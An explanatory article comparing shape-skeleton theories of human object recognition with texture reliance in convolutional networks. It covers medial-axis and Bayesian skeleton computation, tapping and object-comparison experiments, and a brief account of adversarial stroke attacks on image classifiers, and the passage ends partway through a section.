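# Shape skeletons in human object recognition and texture bias in convolutional networks

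## Shape, texture and the two kinds of recogniser

Visual object recognition means sorting things into kinds by how they look. People do it in a fraction of a second, and they can do it when the colour is wrong or from a line drawing alone. Artificial neural networks have also become good enough at it for researchers to ask whether they do it in the same way as people. A picture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) suggests that they may not. It combines the contours of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People still call it a cat, but ResNet-50, an image-recognition network then widely used, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. For the ordinary photograph of the same cat, the network's top answer was "tabby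 cat", at 71.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and found much the same split between people and networks. Researchers still disagree about what that split measures, and part of the disagreement is about terminology.

### Four terms and one cat

Geirhos and colleagues use **shape** to mean the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. They include contours that a silhouette would hide, such as the edge of a cat's foreleg where it crosses the chest.

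**Texture** is a repeating surface pattern that stays recognisable in a small patch. The cat's texture is its fur. A square of fur from the flank looks much like one from the back, and either is enough to suggest a cat. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a working test, in which a pattern counts as a texture if it repeats within patches of various sizes, as a honeycomb does.

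**Global shape** is the overall arrangement of an object's outline and parts, such as an animal's head at one end, tail at the other and four legs underneath. **Local shape** is a short stretch of contour or a small part, wherever it sits in the whole, such as the pointed tip of an ear or the curve of a paw. Two objects can share a global shape but differ in local shape. Kim and colleagues give the example of an iPod and a comic book, which are both rectangular.

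Two edits to the photograph separate the cat's cues fairly well. Cutting it into squares and shuffling them destroys the global shape but keeps the fur and many of the ear tips. Filling the outline with black removes the fur but keeps the global shape. People usually find the silhouette easier to recognise. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bear, which is far easier to recognise as a plain silhouette than as a scrambled photograph. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a more elegant method, with pairs of images built from an identical set of local patches. The patches are arranged differently in each image, so each shows a different object.

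The border between texture and local shape is less clear. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. By that definition, a crowd of bottles side by side counts as a "bottle texture", even though each bottle has a neck and shoulders. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the textures in cue-conflict images also contain contours and bits of silhouette. If they are right, some answers scored as "texture" were responses to local shape.

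### How a convolutional network arrives at a label

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, or CNN. It takes a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and outputs a score for each category. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) plainly explains the steps in between.

The network first applies filters, which are small grids of weights (three by three, for instance). It lays a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a large sum at a vertical edge where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one. The network repeats this calculation at every position and sets negative results to zero. The resulting grid, called a feature map, records how strongly the pattern occurs at each place.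 Each layer has many filters and therefore many maps.

The network then applies pooling. In its common form, max-pooling, the network divides each feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object. But as *What is not where* (2018) points out, after pooling the network retains the fact that a feature occurred somewhere in a region and loses its exact position.

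Filtering and pooling then repeat, with each round applied to the maps from the previous one. A unit in an early layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Deeper units depend on larger areas of the image, so in principle a deep layer can combine an ear in one part of the image with a tail in another. The final layer has one unit per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

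The filters are learned through training rather than written by hand, and most of the networks in this debate were trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers normally use the part that comes from an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this part as over a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, sorted by hand into 1,000 categories, with one correct label per image. During training, software compares the network's scores with the correct label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The weights settle after many passes through the photographs. In 2012, an eight-layer network of this kind, AlexNet, beat all earlier methods on the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin, and CNNs then became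 the dominant method in the field.

### Why the outline is optional

This procedure rewards only the right label. Russakovsky and colleagues judged it infeasible to mark the location of every object in so many pictures, let alone trace its outline, so for classification a picture has the label "tabby cat" but nothing to indicate which pixels make the animal a cat. Baker and colleagues call such training "agnostic" about what information to use. In ordinary photographs, cat fur and cat shape nearly always appear together, so a network that has learned either one will score well.

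Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images from small patches alone. Their BagNet, a modified ResNet-50, computes category scores for each small square of the image separately and then averages them, so it has no access to the whole outline and the positions of the squares do not affect the result. With squares 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of a standard 224-pixel image, the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring categories for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Squares of 17 pixels gave 80.5%, which matches AlexNet. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%, so the outline and everything else that spans more than a small square add about five percentage points over the 33-pixel version, at least on this benchmark.

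BagNets often identify the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Since BagNets simply add up their scores, five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a complete bicycle.

This result shows that patches are enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that an ordinary CNN, with access to the whole image, uses nothing else. Patches can also contain local shape as well as texture, such as the beaks by which BagNets recognise flamingos. The finding is therefore equally compatible with a network that relies on texture and one that relies on small parts, and only experiments that separate the two can decide between them.

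### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a rival to CNNs, the vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts the image into fixed squares, 16 pixels wide in the best-known version, and turns each into a list of numbers with a tag for its position. Its layers then apply self-attention, in which each square's new value is a weighted mixture of information from all the squares. The first layer can therefore combine information from an ear and a tail, whereas a CNN can do this only after its maps have shrunk enough for one filter to cover both.

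The drawback is that a ViT starts with hardly any built-in geometry. It has to learn from data which squares lie next to which, whereas every layer of a CNN is built to use neighbouring pixels together. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformers scored a few points below comparable CNNs when they trained both on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation (techniques that keep a network from memorising its training images). The transformers matched or beat the CNNs only when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

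A network with better access to global shape may still not use it, because the usual training rewards only correct labels. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that the transformers with the highest scores for arrangement had been trained without category labels or on images paired with text. Equally accurate networks trained only on labels scored lower.

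### The skeleton as a description of shape

If people do recognise objects by global shape, one proposal is that the visual system records that shape as a shape skeleton, the set of axes running through the middle of a shape and its parts. In Emory University's *Skeletal shapes key to rapid recognition of objects*, Emory psychologist Stella Lourenco compares it to a child's stick drawing of a person. The drawing leaves out width, clothes and skin, but the lines for the trunk and limbs, and the places where they join, are enough for anyone to see a person.

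The cat's skeleton, constructed geometrically as the medial axis, would be a long line through the body with branches into the legs, tail and head. If the cat grew fat, every contour would move but the skeleton would hardly change. Moving the tail halfway along the back would change the skeleton considerably, even though the fur and most of the contours stayed the same. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2019), in *Skeletal descriptions of shape provide unique perceptual information for object recognition*, value the skeleton because it compactly records how the parts are arranged and lets researchers measure how similar two arrangements are.

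A skeleton is only one way of describing global shape. Someone could recognise the cat from its whole outline, or from a rough list such as "head in front of body, legs below", without computing any axes. Skeletons also suit some objects better than others. James Elder, who studies human and computer vision at York University in Toronto, says in Scientific American's *No Bones about It* that they may work for animals and trees but be inappropriate for a rock or a crumpled newspaper.

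### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep image networks. They searched for the small change to the pixels that would most increase the network's error. The altered picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it incorrectly. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on different photographs, to make mistakes.

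Many researchers define adversarial examples as having only small changes. In the notation of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), *x* is the original image, *x̃* is the altered one, and the distance ‖*x* − *x̃*‖ is very small. The broader definition above drops that condition because some adversarial changes are easy to see. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) drew three small circles on a photograph of a helicopter, leaving most of the helicopter untouched, and a ResNet-50 labelled it an airplane. This is a stroke attack, which consists of a few drawn lines or curves.

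### Correlation, variance and the noise ceiling

The experiments on people use four statistical terms, which one invented example can illustrate. Suppose forty people look at pairs of toy creatures and say whether the two in each pair are the same or different. A pair's dissimilarity is the share of people who answer "different". A skeleton model and a rival model that compares outlines each assign their own dissimilarity to every pair.

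The **correlation**, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the **variance explained**, the share of the variation in people's answers that a model predicts. For example, if the skeleton model correlates with people's answers at 0.4 and the outline model at 0.3, they explain 16% and 9% of the variance. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation.

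Those two figures may overlap, since creatures with similar skeletons tend to have similar outlines. To measure the overlap, the researcher fits both models together. If the pair explains 20%, the overlap is the sum of the two separate figures minus 20%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton model alone | 0.4² | 16% |
| Outline model alone | 0.3² | 9% |
| Both models together | joint fit | 20% |
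| Unique to the skeleton model | 20 − 9 | 11% |
| Unique to the outline model | 20 − 16 | 4% |
| Shared by both | 16 + 9 − 20 | 5% |

The **unique variance** of the skeleton model is the 11% of the variation that it predicts and its rival does not. The figure depends on the choice of rivals, and adding a third model could shrink it. Authors report it either as a share of all the variation (11%) or as a share of what the models jointly explain (11 out of 20, or 55%), which sounds far more impressive. Ayzenberg and Lourenco give both percentages.

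Sixteen per cent may be a better result than it looks, because people disagree with one another and sometimes press the wrong key, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. The **noise ceiling** is an estimate of how well the true model, the one that generated the answers, would do against data this noisy. A simple way to estimate it is to split the forty people at random into two groups, correlate the groups' answers, and average the correlation over many different splits. If that average is 0.5, a model with a correlation of 0.4 is not far below the ceiling.

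### Three questions from separate literatures

This section covers whether people use shape skeletons to recognise objects and whether networks trained on photographs rely on texture. It also covers whether any difference in the cues they use explains why a few drawn strokes can make a network misname an object that a person would still recognise.

The second question has no agreed answer as of 2026. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard networks favour texture over shape when the two conflict. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, and Kim and colleagues doubt that the usual test can settle the question.

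The third question is the hardest, partly because few of the researchers involved were trying to answer it. The work on skeletons comes from psychologists, who asked people to compare unfamiliar objects. Ayzenberg and Lourenco included AlexNet among their rival models, but they were testing how well it predicted human judgments, not whether it relies on texture. The work on texture comes mainly from researchers comparing networks with human observers. Nara and Matsui wanted attacks that a person could draw and describe. Strokes add edges to a picture, and a network might fail on them whichever cue it normally uses, so the findings that people use skeletons and networks use texture don't establish why strokes fool networks. Testing whether reliance on texture is the reason would take networks that differ in their use of shape but are otherwise alike, with the same strokes drawn on the same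 images.

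## How a skeleton is computed from an outline

A computer program that starts with only an outline needs a rule to find the skeleton's axes, and so would a visual system. Most of the rules in use are corrected versions of one that Harry Blum introduced in the 1960s for image analysis.

### Discs inside an outline

A disc inside a closed outline is maximal if no larger disc inside the outline contains it. The **medial axis** is the set of centres of the maximal discs, each stored with the radius of its disc. *The many facets of shape* describes maximal discs as touching the outline in at least two places without crossing it.

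The medial axis is also where the flames of a grass fire would meet if the whole outline were lit at once and the fire burned inward at constant speed. The time the fire takes to reach a point on the axis is proportional to the radius of the disc centred there.

In a rectangle 6 units long and 2 high, the largest discs have radius 1 and touch both long sides. Their centres form a horizontal segment halfway up. The segment is 4 units long because it stops 1 unit short of each end, where the disc also touches the short side. Smaller maximal discs touch one long side and one short side. Their centres lie on the line that bisects the corner between those sides, and their radii shrink from 1 to 0 towards the corner. Each of these four branches is the diagonal of a square of side 1, so it is √2 long, or about 1.41. The complete axis consists of the horizontal segment with two branches at each end.

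The centres and radii are enough to rebuild the shape exactly, because the discs together cover the shape and nothing else. No disc reaches outside the outline, since each was chosen to fit inside it. The discs also leave no gaps, because any interior point is the centre of some small disc that fits inside the outline, and that disc is either maximal or lies within a larger disc that is. *Stability and Computation of Medial Axes* (Attali, Boissonnat and Edelsbrunner, 2009) calls this a reversible code. It also reports a proof that the axis always has the same connections as the shape. The axis of a ring, for instance, is a closed loop.

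The outline cannot be recovered from the centre points without the radii, because each point could belong to a disc of any size. Experimenters can therefore keep the centres and change the radii to make an object with the same skeleton but a different surface form (the thickness and taper of its parts).

Most outlines are harder to handle than a rectangle. Calculating the exact medial axis of a curved shape can mean solving a system of polynomial equations, and Attali and colleagues knew of no program that could do this for curved shapes in general. Programs usually approximate the medial axis by placing many points along the outline and dividing the plane into cells, so that each cell contains everything nearer to its own point than to any other. The border between two cells is equally far from their two points, so the borders that lie wholly inside a flat shape approximate its medial axis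 if the points are close enough together.

### A small bump and a long branch

If a pointed bump 0.05 high and 0.1 wide at the base is added to the middle of the rectangle's upper side, the medial axis gains a branch, because a branch runs into every outward corner and the bump's tip is one. Just below the tip, the maximal discs are tiny and touch both faces of the bump. Farther down, they touch the two ends of its base and grow until they reach the opposite side of the rectangle, at a radius of almost exactly 1. The new branch is 1.05 long, running from the tip at height 2.05 to the central segment at height 1.

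A bump 0.001 high would add a branch 1.001 long. However small the bump becomes, its branch never gets shorter than 1. The medial axis is notorious for this instability, which causes problems in practice because an outline traced from a digital photograph follows the edges of pixels and is full of tiny corners.

The rest of the axis barely changes. The central segment shifts by less than a thousandth of a unit around the bump and does not move elsewhere. Attali and colleagues give the general result that, after a small enough change to the outline, every point of the old axis still has a point of the new axis close by, but the new axis may also have new branches. For smooth solids, the new axis stays close to the old one throughout if the surface changes only slightly in position, direction and curvature. A pointed bump does not meet this condition because it changes the surface's direction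 and curvature too much, even when it is too low to see.

The medial axis also doesn't match how people see a rectangle, even one without a bump, because people see a single bar and the medial axis has five pieces.

### Pruning

A pruned skeleton is a medial axis from which a program has removed the branches caused by small bumps. The program can't identify these branches by length, because they can be similar in length to the branches of genuine corners. In this example, the bump's branch is 1.05 long and the corner's is 1.41.

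Attali and colleagues describe two better criteria. The first is how much shortening the branches changes the shape. The program trims branches from their tips, rebuilds the shape from the remaining discs, and stops when the result differs too much from the original. The second is the distance between the points where a disc touches the outline. Along nearly the whole of the bump's branch, each disc touches the outline at two points only 0.1 apart, however large the disc is.

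| Piece of the axis | Length | Disc radius | Half the distance between contacts | Area lost if removed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central segment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.86 |
| Each corner branch | 1.41 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bump's branch | 1.05 | 0 to 1 | at most 0.05 | less than 0.0025 |

With a cut-off of 0.1 for half the distance between contacts, the bump's branch disappears, each corner branch loses the last 0.2 of its length, and the central segment stays whole. Frédéric Chazal and André Lieutier proved that, except at certain cut-offs, this kind of pruning removes the instability, so a small enough change to the outline moves the pruned skeleton only slightly.

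Choosing the cut-off is difficult. Suppose the rectangle had a tail 3 units long and 0.1 wide. The discs inside the tail would touch its two sides at points 0.1 apart, just like the discs under the bump, so a cut-off of 0.1 would delete the tail as well. It would also disconnect two large blobs joined by an equally thin bar. The area criterion handles the tail better, since the tail has an area of about 0.3 units, but someone still has to decide how much area can be lost. Attali and colleagues concede that often no single cut-off suits the whole shape.

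### The Bayesian skeleton

Feldman and Singh (2006), in *Bayesian estimation of the shape skeleton*, start from a different question: which skeleton is most likely to have produced this outline? They treat the shape as something that grew. "Ribs" sprout from both sides of each axis, roughly at right angles to it, with random errors in their direction and length. The tips of the ribs form the outline. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an outcome back to its likely cause, then gives

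*p*(skeleton | shape) ∝ *p*(shape | skeleton) × *p*(skeleton)

The left side is the probability of a skeleton given the outline. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the formula omits a divisor that is the same for every candidate skeleton. The likelihood, *p*(shape | skeleton), is high when fairly regular ribs from that skeleton would end on the outline. The prior, *p*(skeleton), is the probability of the skeleton before the outline is considered. Every branch multiplies the prior by a fixed probability, and every bend in an axis lowers it further, with sharp bends lowering it more than slight ones. The prior is therefore higher for skeletons with few, straight branches.

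A branch stays only if it raises the product of the prior and the likelihood. As an invented example, suppose the expected rib length is 1, with a typical error of 0.05, and each extra branch multiplies the prior by 0.1. Three outline points lie on the bump, and their ribs are too long by 0.025, 0.05 and 0.025. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these excesses lower the likelihood by a factor of about 2.1. A new branch that explained the three points perfectly would raise the likelihood by that factor but lower the prior by a factor of 10, so the skeleton is better without it. If the bump were instead a limb 1 unit long, the rib to a point at its tip would be 20 typical errors too long. This would lower the likelihood by far more than a factor of 10, so the limb gets a branch.

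To find the best skeleton, Feldman and Singh start with an ordinary medial axis, which includes spurious branches, and drop the branches that fail this test. Their program then alternates between two steps. It assigns each outline point to the place on the skeleton its rib most likely came from, then adjusts the axes slightly to raise the overall probability.

The skeletons look right. A rectangle gets a single axis with no forks. A human figure keeps essentially the same skeleton when Feldman and Singh roughen its whole outline, and also when they roughen only one arm and one leg, which defeats methods that smooth every part equally. But the evidence in the paper is a set of pictures. Feldman and Singh call the natural appearance of the skeletons "instant psychophysics", although they tested no participants. They do make a testable claim, that the strength of the evidence for a branch should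 predict how much the corresponding part stands out to an observer.

The approach gives up some exactness in return. Its axes need not run through the precise middle of a part, and it treats irregularities in the outline as noise even when they matter. A notch in a rectangle, for example, might be an accident of the outline or a bite that someone has taken out. Feldman and Singh accept that telling these apart may require knowledge of the context. They also present the method as a theory of what the visual system is trying to compute, and do not claim that the brain follows the same steps as their program.

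### The distance between two skeletons

To compare two skeletons, as recognition requires, Ayzenberg and Lourenco place one over the other so that their centres of mass coincide, then rotate one in the picture plane in 15° steps until the two fit as closely as possible. They measure the distance from each point on one skeleton to the nearest point on the other, and use the average of these distances as the pair's dissimilarity.

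Four points per skeleton are enough to show the arithmetic. In skeleton A, the ends of the body are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the tips of the two limbs are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Skeleton B has the same body, but its limbs are shifted one unit in opposite directions along it, so their tips are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Point on B | Nearest point on A | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 0 |
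| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

Both centres of mass lie at (0, 0), and the average distance is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Turning B by 15° in the better direction raises this to about 0.76, and no other step brings it below 0.5, so the final distance is 0.5. Ayzenberg and Lourenco did the same in three dimensions, with 2,997 points per object.

This measure does not include radii, so thickening a limb does not affect it. Bending a limb changes the measure because it moves the limb's points in a way that no rotation of the whole skeleton can undo. The measure also ignores which part a point belongs to, so a point on a leg can have its nearest match on a tail.

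The other family of methods, graph matching, compares how the branches connect. *Shock Graphs and Shape Matching* (Siddiqi, Shokoufandeh and colleagues, 1997) builds its graphs from changes in radius along the medial axis. The radius can change steadily, as in a tapering tip, stay constant between parallel sides, reach a minimum at a neck, or reach a maximum in the middle of a blob. Each such stretch or point becomes a node, called a "shock". Links run from the thick central parts, which the grass fire reaches last, to the thinner parts it reaches earlier. The graph of the 6-by-2 rectangle has five nodes, with the central segment at the top and the four corner branches below it.

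Their program pairs nodes across the two graphs when they have similar geometry and a similar pattern of branches beneath them, then works down through those branches. It can leave nodes unpaired, which helps when part of an object is hidden or a spurious branch remains. The program matched 14 of 15 test silhouettes, including tools, hands and horses, to the correct one of nine class prototypes, and ranked the correct prototype a close second for the other. The test was small, and the graphs depend on a clean axis. If the axis were computed exactly, the rectangle's 0.05 bump would double the number of nodes from five to ten, because it would also split the central segment in two.

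A skeleton's graph stays the same when the shape bends, since a bent leg still joins the body at the same place. But different shapes can have the same graph. In *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, nearly all the quadrilaterals had the same branching pattern and differed only in the lengths and angles of the segments. (The two skeletal models in that study also fitted its human data poorly.) Siddiqi and colleagues include the geometry of each node in the match, so they don't rely on connections alone.

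### What people would do if they compared skeletons

Based on their geometry, skeletons could be used to recognize objects. Experiments can test whether people do use them by checking the theory's predictions.

Someone who recognises objects by their skeletons should still recognise an object well when its thickness changes, as when the cat grew fat, although the exact medial axis changes a little. If the rectangle slims from 2 units to 1, its central segment grows from 4 units to 5 and its forks shrink. A skeleton without forks would hardly change. The same person should also cope with a rough contour, provided that the visual system prunes the skeleton or does something equivalent. Tolerance to bending depends on how skeletons are compared. It follows from matching their connections, but much less clearly from averaging the distances between them after a rigid rotation.

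Some of these predictions also fit rival explanations. For example, a blurred copy of the whole outline would also change little if the outline were roughened. A more telling test is to compare edits that alter the picture by the same amount. If people use skeletons to recognize objects, sliding a limb along the body should make an object look more different than fattening the limb does.

A program can compute a skeleton from a single outline without having seen any other member of the category. If people can do the same, one example of an unfamiliar kind of object should be enough for them to recognise others with the same arrangement of parts. Ayzenberg (2020) argues this in *Unique contributions of skeletal structure to shape perception and object recognition*, and in *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) extend the argument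 to infants who have seen just one object.

### Depth and background

The constructions so far start from a flat outline. For a solid object such as a cat, balls replace discs, and their centres usually form surfaces. The medial axis of a brick, for example, is a set of flat surfaces that meet along edges. In a long round tube, however, the centres lie on a line away from the ends. The stick-like skeletons in the psychological experiments suit objects made of such tubes, and Ayzenberg and Lourenco built their objects that way. They took the coordinates of each skeleton from the software that had generated the object, so they did not have to recover the skeleton from a picture.

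The eye receives only flat images, and a cat's flat skeleton changes with the viewpoint. For example, a tail that points straight at the viewer adds no branch to the cat's silhouette. Ayzenberg and Lourenco say nobody knows how the visual system would get a three-dimensional skeleton from flat images. They suggest it might combine a few flat skeletons, such as one from each eye, or first estimate the depth and slant of the visible surfaces. Siddiqi and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by storing a separate graph for each sufficiently different view, because three-dimensional parts had proved very hard to extract reliably in computer vision.

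A skeleton can be computed only after the object has been separated from its background. Feldman and Singh's method needs a boundary with one side already assigned to the object, because the ribs have to grow towards the outline from inside. If the wrong side is assigned, the method will fit a skeleton to the gap between two objects. Siddiqi and colleagues used a separate program to cut their tools out of photographs, and they note that shadows and highlights may still have slightly distorted some of the outlines. In *An integrated Bayesian approach to shape representation and perceptual organization*, Feldman, Singh and colleagues propose extending the Bayesian method to the choice between object and background, so that the skeleton would help to find the object as well as describe it. Until such a method works on ordinary photographs, a computed skeleton can be only as accurate as the outline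 it is computed from. A line drawn across an object would alter the skeleton only if the step that separates object from background included the line in the outline.

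## Experiments with adults

If the human visual system computes shape skeletons, people are not aware of it. Psychologists therefore look for evidence of skeletons in behaviour, either in where people touch a shape or in how they compare unfamiliar objects.

### Tapping a shape

Firestone and Scholl (2014), in *Please Tap the Shape, Anywhere You Like*, stopped 1,480 pedestrians in New York's Times Square and asked each to tap once anywhere inside a shape on a tablet. Each person saw one outline and did not see where anyone else had tapped. The method came from the psychologist Joseph Psotka, who in 1978 had people draw a single dot inside a shape on paper.

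The pooled taps lay close to the medial axis. On a triangle, which 200 people tapped, the average tap was 0.39 cm from the nearest point of the axis. For comparison, Firestone and Scholl had a computer scatter 200 random points over the triangle 50,000 times. The closest random set averaged 0.69 cm. On a rectangle, which 400 people tapped, the average was 0.50 cm for the real taps and 1.06 cm for the closest random set.

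Taps in the rectangle were on average 0.57 cm from its two diagonals. That is only about four pixels farther than from the medial axis, but chance would rarely produce the difference (*p* = 0.007). The comparison also favoured the diagonals, because they are 10% longer in total and a longer line is more likely to pass near any given tap. People separately preferred the centre of a shape, whatever its axis. Taps were sparse on either side of the rectangle's centre, and in a longer, guitar-like shape these gaps stayed beside the centre instead of moving outwards with the forks of the axis.

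People might tap near the medial axis just because they avoid the edges so as not to miss the shape, since much of the axis is as far from the edges as possible. Firestone and Scholl tested this with a triangle that had its tip cut off. One group of 140 people saw the figure alone. For another 140, a red triangular sticker covered its top edge, so it looked like the lower part of a whole triangle. Both groups could tap the same area, but the second group's taps were closer to the axis of the whole triangle, averaging 0.41 cm from it compared with 0.76 cm for the first group. Avoiding the edges of the white area would not produce this difference, but avoiding only the edges that seem to belong to the object might, because people would have seen the upper edge as part of the sticker.

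Firestone and Scholl described the rectangle task to 100 people online and asked them to pick the likely result from nine pictures of tap patterns. Only three chose the medial axis, fewer than the eleven or so expected by chance. Most chose either a random scatter or a clump in the middle. Since so few people expected the medial axis, the pedestrians were probably not trying to give the experimenters what they wanted. The result also counts against Feldman and Singh's idea that the natural look of a computed skeleton is a kind of experiment on perception.

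### Which skeleton the taps follow

In *Skeletal representations of shape in human vision*, Ayzenberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the task with 2,062 pedestrians to compare pruned with unpruned skeletons. They collected 200 valid taps for each of ten shapes.

Ayzenberg and colleagues also changed the statistics by assuming that each person aims at a random point on the skeleton, or at the centre of the shape, and misses by a random amount. They then calculated how probable the real taps were under each candidate. This replaced average distance to the nearest axis, which favours skeletons with more branches. On that measure, a grid of points filling the whole shape would score better than any skeleton, because every tap would land near a point. Under the new method, a long skeleton spreads its predicted taps over more places, so its length no longer gives it an advantage.

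On a plain rectangle, a T, a square and an arc, the medial axis fitted people's taps better than the principal axes, which are straight lines through the centre of mass along the shape's length and width. It also fitted better than an edge-avoidance model, in which people tap at random within a smaller region inside the shape. The margin over edge avoidance was smallest for the square, and the uncertainty ranges of the two fits overlap for all four shapes. Ayzenberg and colleagues concede that a subtler strategy of avoiding whichever edges are nearest would predict almost the same taps as the medial axis and is hard to rule out.

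Four more groups saw a rectangle with either a notch in its border or a hole inside it. The candidates were the exact medial axis and two pruned skeletons. The leniently pruned skeleton keeps the branches into the rectangle's corners but drops those caused by the notch or hole, while the stringently pruned one drops both kinds. Each score below combines how improbable the taps are under a candidate with a penalty for its adjustable parameters, so lower is better.

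| Rectangle with | Lenient pruning | Stringent pruning | Exact medial axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small notch | 3,130 | 3,200 | 3,158 |
| Large notch | 3,165 | 3,211 | 3,208 |
| Small hole | 3,128 | 3,273 | 3,171 |
| Large hole | 3,191 | 3,210 | 3,282 |

The leniently pruned skeleton matched people's taps best in every case. People tapped into the corners, but their taps showed no sign of extra branches around the missing piece, even when the notch was 2.3 cm deep in a rectangle 8.8 cm high. This is hard to reconcile with the exact medial axis. It is also hard to reconcile with Feldman and Singh's method, which leaves out the corner branches and which Ayzenberg and colleagues cite as an example of stringent pruning.

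The result also contradicts Firestone and Scholl, who had found that taps on a notched triangle and a notched rectangle followed the exact medial axis, extra branches included. Ayzenberg and colleagues suspect that the earlier analysis unfairly favored the longer axis. Firestone and Scholl had checked for this, at least roughly, by comparing the notched shape's axis with taps on the shape without a notch. It fit those taps no better than the shorter axis did. The earlier shapes were outlines, while the later ones were white silhouettes on black, where a dark notch might have discouraged people from tapping nearby. Ayzenberg and colleagues doubt this because people still tapped near the outer corners, which were just as close to the black background. In both studies, taps followed some version of the medial axis, but how the visual system treats a notch remains unresolved.

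The last experiment used four black crescents to mark the corners of a rectangle or a square. People see a complete shape in such displays, although most of its border is blank. The exact medial axis of the crescents runs out through the gaps between them. People's taps fitted the pruned skeleton of the complete shape better than this exact axis, with fit scores of 3,176 against 3,197 for the rectangle and 2,676 against 2,691 for the square (lower is better). The published distances between taps and axes for these two shapes match those for the notched rectangles to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The comparison with random tapping is therefore unreliable here, but the fit scores are separate figures.

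It is unclear why people tend to touch a shape along its skeleton. Both teams suggest that computing the skeleton draws attention to points along it, so people with no reason to prefer one spot tend to pick one of those. Even if they are right, the visual system could compute a shape's skeleton without using it to recognise objects.

### Comparing objects

Ayzenberg and Lourenco cite earlier evidence that people are better at telling objects apart by their skeletons than by the orientation of their parts. In one experiment, ten observers briefly saw two stick figures side by side and judged whether they were the same apart from a rotation. Each figure had three jointed arms and a short stub. When the figures differed, either some of the branches had swivelled or the stub had moved to a different joint. The observers caught 86% of the moved stubs but only 52 to 76% of the swivels, even though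 swivelling several branches changed far more of the picture. When ten new observers saw shaded, solid-looking figures, the rates were 83% and 54 to 76%.

The stick figures were already little more than skeletons. The experimenters also treated the skeleton as unchanged when an arm swivelled, because the arm still joined the body at the same place. By Ayzenberg and Lourenco's own distance measure, the same swivel would be a change. The result therefore supports the idea that people notice how parts connect more than it supports that measure.

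For their first experiment, Ayzenberg and Lourenco generated 30 skeletons, each made of three curved segments joined at random points, and gave each one five surface forms, making 150 novel objects. They showed 42 students two objects at a time, turned up to 30° to either side, and asked whether they were the same object. The two always had the same surface form, so only the skeleton could differ. Students took about two seconds per pair and were right 80% of the time. Ayzenberg and Lourenco used the share of correct answers for each pair as a measure of its dissimilarity, reasoning that people rarely confuse objects that look very different.

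Skeletal distance correlated with this dissimilarity at *r* = 0.30, which is 9% of the variance. The four rival models did about as well, and none of the five was significantly better than the others. The Gabor-jet model compares the responses of small edge filters at a grid of places in the two images, and GIST summarises similar responses over 16 large regions. The other two are HMAX, a layered network modelled on the visual system, and AlexNet. Ayzenberg and Lourenco report correlations of 0.25 to 0.32 for these four models, although their methods section gives 0.34 for AlexNet's best layer.

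The reported noise ceiling of 0.50, based on split halves, is a cautious estimate. Both halves are noisy and each includes only half the students, whereas the models had to predict the average of all 42. The standard correction for both problems would raise the ceiling to about 0.8. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable relative to a ceiling of 0.50 but rather low relative to 0.8.

Together, the five models explained 20.5% of the variance in people's judgments. Skeletal distance uniquely explained 6.6 points of this, the largest unique share of any model. It explained 9% on its own, so only about 2.4 points overlapped with the four image-based models. Those four would together have explained 13.9% without it, including about 11.5 points that skeletal distance did not explain.

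### Sliding a part along the body

A theory without skeletons could also explain the first experiment. People might store only coarse relations between parts, such as "one part on each side of a third", and objects with similar skeletons tend to share those relations.

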